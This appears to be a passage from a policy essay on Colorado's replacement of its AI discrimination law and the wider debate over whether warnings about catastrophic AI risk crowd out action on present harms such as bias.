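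A replacement bill appeared on 1 May and passed within two weeks, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The new act drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, which the law firm Davis Polk (2026) counts among the old act's most controversial elements. It leaves mostly a set of rights for people who have already had a bad result.

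Suppose an employer in Denver ranks job applicants with software that marks down graduates of women's colleges. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to assess the tool and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Under the new act, it has to give notice that it uses such software. If it rejects a woman, it must explain the software's role to her within 30 days. She can ask the employer to correct false data about her and to have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

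None of this is likely to expose the fault. Her college is recorded correctly, so she has nothing to correct, and the act gives her no right to have her score changed. The person who reconsiders her application sees only her file, and the bias is visible only across hundreds of files. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new act sets out how courts should divide the blame between the employer and the software's maker, but she would have to suspect that something was wrong before she could use either.

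The new duties start on 1 January 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave in *A view from DC* on 20 November. Enforcement may take longer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the April order also covers any replacement law from the same session and protects companies from enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Gibson (2026) noted in *xAI v. Weiser* that the case was still open in June. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

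The attorney general has also said his office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce still asked, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

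Nobody in this history argued that Colorado should spend its time on catastrophic risk instead. Companies objected to the cost and liability, and the federal government objected to the law's approach to race and sex. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also describes a wider worry about overregulation, reflected in Washington's efforts to override state laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. The law's architect, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that the first version was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

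Three states have a frontier law. Colorado is not one of them, yet its rules on discrimination still lost most of their force. This shows that a law on present harms can fail without competition from frontier bills, though such bills may still crowd out these laws in other states. Anyone who blames a frontier law for a similar retreat elsewhere has to show that industry pressure alone would not have caused it.

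The Colorado legislature also passed a Chatbot Safety Act, which addresses a different present harm. Polis signed it on 29 May, two weeks after the weaker discrimination law. This fits the message test, in which messages about children did much better than messages about inequality, but one state's session is weak evidence of a trend.

### Who decides what counts as a risk

The claim about the power to define risk is the hardest to test, because nobody can count definitions that were never written. It has some support, since drafts of the EU's Code for a time treated discrimination as an optional risk, and the American definition of catastrophe leaves out people who wrongly lose benefits.

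Critics from poorer countries object to both camps. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the dangers of AI for the global South. It mentions the misinformation campaigns Kenya suffered before large language models existed, and asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries rank extinction first.

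A UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe. Even this committee left bias off its list of near-term security risks, which consisted of cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation.

Ministers also removed bias from the British institute's remit, and the White House told NIST to drop diversity and misinformation. Kak is right that a few people draw the boundaries, but fear of extinction had little to do with where they drew them in these cases.

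Musk's foundation paid for warnings about catastrophe, and his company has sued to stop one law on discrimination and another on fake nude images. This record gives critics good grounds to suspect his motives, but it does not show that talk of catastrophe crowds out action on present harms. When the federal government joined the Colorado case, it relied on equal protection, and its arguments would have been the same without any open letters warning of catastrophe.

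### Harms that add up

Some researchers reject the division between present harms and catastrophic risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption each weaken society a little, and they make one another worse, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

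An illustrative calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance each year of a severe cyberattack. While people trust their institutions, one such attack in 1,000 leads to a general breakdown. After years of erosion, one in 50 does:

before: 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000 a year

after: 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/500 a year

The risk of collapse is twenty times higher, although attacks are no more frequent. Halving the number of attacks would lower it to 1 in 1,000, while restoring the lost trust would return it to 1 in 10,000. In a case like this, someone who cared only about collapse would still have a strong reason to work on disinformation.

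Brauner and Chan similarly argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. The two researchers, one of whom works on AI safety at Oxford, wrote in 2023, during the exchange of open letters.

The argument depends on the figures in the example, which are invented. Misinformation and surveillance plausibly make a society more fragile, but it is much less clear that biased credit scores do, at least by enough to matter. Justifying action on present harms by their effect on catastrophe also gives those harms too little weight. The woman in Denver has been wronged whether or not her rejection brings society closer to collapse, yet by this standard her case would rank below almost any test for pathogens.

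In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make a different case for unity. They reviewed the research literature and found that much work labelled AI safety concerns practical problems in existing systems, such as resisting hostile inputs and understanding a model's decisions. They argue that treating safety as a synonym for preventing extinction leaves out researchers who do this work and may put off people who reject the more dramatic claims. Their review weakens the idea of two rival camps, but it is in some tension with the co-authorship data. Researchers may be working on related problems and still seldom collaborate.

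In a 2023 article on short- and long-term AI risks, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argue for separating the assessment of a risk from the politics around it. A company may profit from a warning that is true. Testers should determine whether a model can help make a nerve agent, regardless of why a chief executive raised the possibility. The executive's motives do matter when a legislature decides whose draft bill to start from. Sætra and Danaher fear that if people keep confusing risk assessment with politics, nobody will manage short- or long-term risks properly.

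People who want to keep catastrophic risk separate answer that a broad definition of safety leaves out what makes catastrophic risk special. They point to its irreversibility and to the principle behind *Big bang, low bar*, that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A single list of AI harms ranked mainly by how often they occur violates that principle. The Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority used much the same kind of ranking.

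This reply is strong for a regulator's tests but weaker for a research field. Nothing is lost if experts on bias and pathogens attend the same conference. But a regulator needs different tests for the two harms, because an auditor can find discrimination by examining 10,000 past decisions, while there are no past AI-assisted pandemics to examine.
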